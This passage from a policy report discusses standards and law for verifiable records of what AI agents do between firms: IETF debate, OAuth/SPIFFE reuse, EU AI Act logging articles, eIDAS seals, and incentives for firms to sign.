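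Several people noticed the gap, according to draft minutes that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides. The names in the minutes are provisional. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, but an audit is useful only if someone can still identify who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the group would treat durable ownership as a missing piece or assume that others were handling it. Thomas Hardjono asked about ways to record an agent's owner for legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested in this.

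Ted Hardie made the most promising suggestion for the valve purchase. He proposed rewriting the charter around passing context across trust boundaries and between several parties, which resembles Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit context. Brian Trammell wanted an even narrower scope, limited to a minimal set of primitives. He thought an identifier that travels with the task, plus simple rules for passing it on, might be worth standardising.

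Stephen Farrell was more sceptical. He argued that the authorisation data agents would pass around is very complicated, and that nobody had built a proof of concept showing that software can handle it safely. He wanted the group to wait until others had built one and then fill the gaps. Liu and Yu's prototype partly addresses his objection, but they tested it without independent organisations, so the objection still stands for firms that don't trust each other.

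### What the other bodies cover

The Linux Foundation hosts A2A and MCP, the protocols that firms actually use. The chairs in Vienna stressed that an IETF group could coordinate with these projects but not direct them. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the projects' developers would rebuild on a new IETF layer when they already manage sessions and context at scale. Another participant pointed out that the MCP project had been removing sessions from its protocol. A2A already has an identifier that agents share when they work towards the same goal. Trammell suggested that the IETF could define what such an identifier means and leave A2A to carry it. That division of labour looks realistic. A developer from the MCP project had proposed a change to the charter, which the proponents took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

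The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone, such as that firm B is an approved supplier, which the holder can show to others. It could carry a test result like the one in the previous section. The Decentralized Identity Foundation develops protocols and software that use the same identifiers, including a way for their holders to exchange encrypted messages. The work of both bodies helps A find out who B is and what others have said about B. A further agreement would have to define the signed record of what B did with A's request.

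China has a national standard for agent interconnection, so a firm with suppliers there may have to make its systems work with two sets of rules. An exact byte format for the record would make this easier, because a gateway could translate the surrounding messages without changing the signed bytes in B's record.

### Reuse or new design

Respondents to NIST are split between those who want standards for agents to evolve from existing ones and those who want something revolutionary. Galluzzo says the first group is larger.

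NIST leans the same way, arguing in its August post that many uses of agents fit the authorisation patterns people already rely on to share access to digital tools. The practical case is strong because firms already run OAuth and SPIFFE, attackers have tested both for years, and a firm that extends them needs no second identity system. Trammell made a related point in Vienna, describing agents as just programs talking to each other, though he thought their constantly changing connections were new.

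Opponents of reusing existing frameworks can cite the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity. Kantara planned to extend its framework of identity risks to cover agents but concluded that they needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Agents can exist for only seconds, have no fixed location, and can be copied at scale. An agent's capabilities can also grow while its permissions stay the same. However, Kantara was adapting a framework built around people, so its experience is weaker evidence against reusing SPIFFE, which was made for programs.

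A stronger objection concerns delegation. Kathleen Moriarty wrote in the Vienna chat that OAuth had been found not to fit and that alternatives already existed. Cullen Jennings of Cisco thought some uses might have no reasonably secure solution today. Even the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity layer that agents depend on is "still maturing".

The choice between reusing existing standards and designing new ones is less stark for signed records than for identity. Existing envelopes, signatures, logs and timestamps can all carry B's answer. A standard would still need to define the fields, what each link means, and when A must also sign. Reuse is the better starting point because a mistake in a field definition is much easier to repair than one in a new signature protocol. The handshake in *InterSAGE* shows how easily mistakes in a new protocol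 happen.

Many of the companies in this debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Identity software vendors gain if agents become another kind of account for their products to manage. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, says on its blog that its comments to NIST compared prompt injection to attempts to fool a face scanner. The Vienna presenters worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. Most of these firms build or run networks, so a new layer close to the network would fall within their field.

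iProov, which sells face verification, has released an open specification for proving that a human approved an action. It argues that a passkey shows that somebody unlocked an account but can't show whether the person or the agent gave the approval. This gap matters when a manager at A raises the agent's spending limit to 5,000 euros. A face scan is one way to close it, and iProov has an obvious commercial reason to prefer that method. Galluzzo's warning about consent exhaustion applies to any method, since a manager who gets fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

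### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring such records, but its record-keeping requirement covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that compares valve prices would normally fall outside that category, so the Act would not require A, B or C to log the purchase.

Suppose instead that B's agent ranks job applicants for A. Article 12 then requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after it reaches the market, and to let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result, only for systems that identify people remotely by biometrics.

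Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system.

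Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires a signature, a digest or a common format. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the final article omits that requirement. Technical standards under the Act may still supply some of the detail. As the law stands, B could meet the logging duty with an ordinary database that it can edit.

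The articles also do not specify how to link the logs of different firms. If B rents its model from another company, part of the evidence may sit in that company's logs, and the articles do not require a shared task identifier to connect them to B's. Authorities can request logs from a provider, but Articles 12 and 19 give a business partner like A no such right. Logs kept for only six months may also be gone by the time an auditor arrives two years later.

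An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month.

Another EU law, the eIDAS Regulation, gives some electronic signatures extra legal weight but doesn't require anyone to sign. A company can use an electronic seal, which is in effect a signature by the firm instead of a person. If a seal meets the regulation's highest standard, called "qualified", courts presume that the data is intact and came from the stated firm. They similarly presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate. If B put a qualified seal on its answer, B would have to rebut the presumption to disown the "12.50". A qualified seal needs a certificate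 from a supervised provider and a certified device to hold the key, so it costs more than an ordinary key pair.

### Why a firm might sign anyway

Without a law requiring signed records, customers may be the first to demand them. *In 2027, "the agent did it" stops being an excuse* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that SailPoint, an identity software vendor, expects large companies to start refusing outside agents access to their systems unless partners can prove cryptographically who owns the agent and what it is allowed to do. SailPoint also expects a mandatory US standard. According to its research, 79% of enterprises run agents in production and 2% have identity controls designed for them. SailPoint sells such controls, so its forecasts are weak evidence, but the first could come true without a new law if a few large buyers insisted on such proof.

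Contracts could also fill the gaps that Article 19 leaves. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the report from a May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, and for common formats for documenting incidents. They also discussed how hard it is to reproduce an incident afterwards, which makes evidence recorded at the time more valuable. A's contract could require B to sign every answer, keep C's signed replies for five years and hand them over in a dispute.

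At the conference that Biometric Update covered, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Those regulations wouldn't help A if it paid for the valves by bank transfer. A large body of law covers delegation, but courts and legislators developed it for human representatives such as estate agents. Rinearson welcomes the new protocols and thinks lasting trust will also need regulation.

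B's lawyers may see a signature mainly as a risk, because it would give A the best evidence in a dispute over whether B ever quoted 12.50 euros. B gains from signing mostly when the fault lies elsewhere, so careful firms with honest sources should want records, while careless firms should want to avoid them. This gives A a reason to ask for signatures before the first order, since A can learn something about B from a refusal. It also suggests that voluntary adoption will be slowest among the firms whose records A would most like to see.

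Small firms face a different problem, which is staffing. Signing takes milliseconds and the software is often free, but somebody has to guard the keys, respond if they are stolen, update the verifier and keep old records readable. A five-person valve dealer has nobody to do this. If every large customer also demands its own format, the dealer has to do the work several times over. Small firms therefore have the most to gain from a common standard, but they are the least able to send people to the meetings where it is written.

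The dealer could pay a platform to sign on its behalf, as it already pays a provider to process cards. The records would then show only that the platform vouches for the dealer. A can reduce the need for this by asking for less when the stakes are lower. NIST's tenets allow this too, because organisations apply them according to the risk of the agent's transactions.
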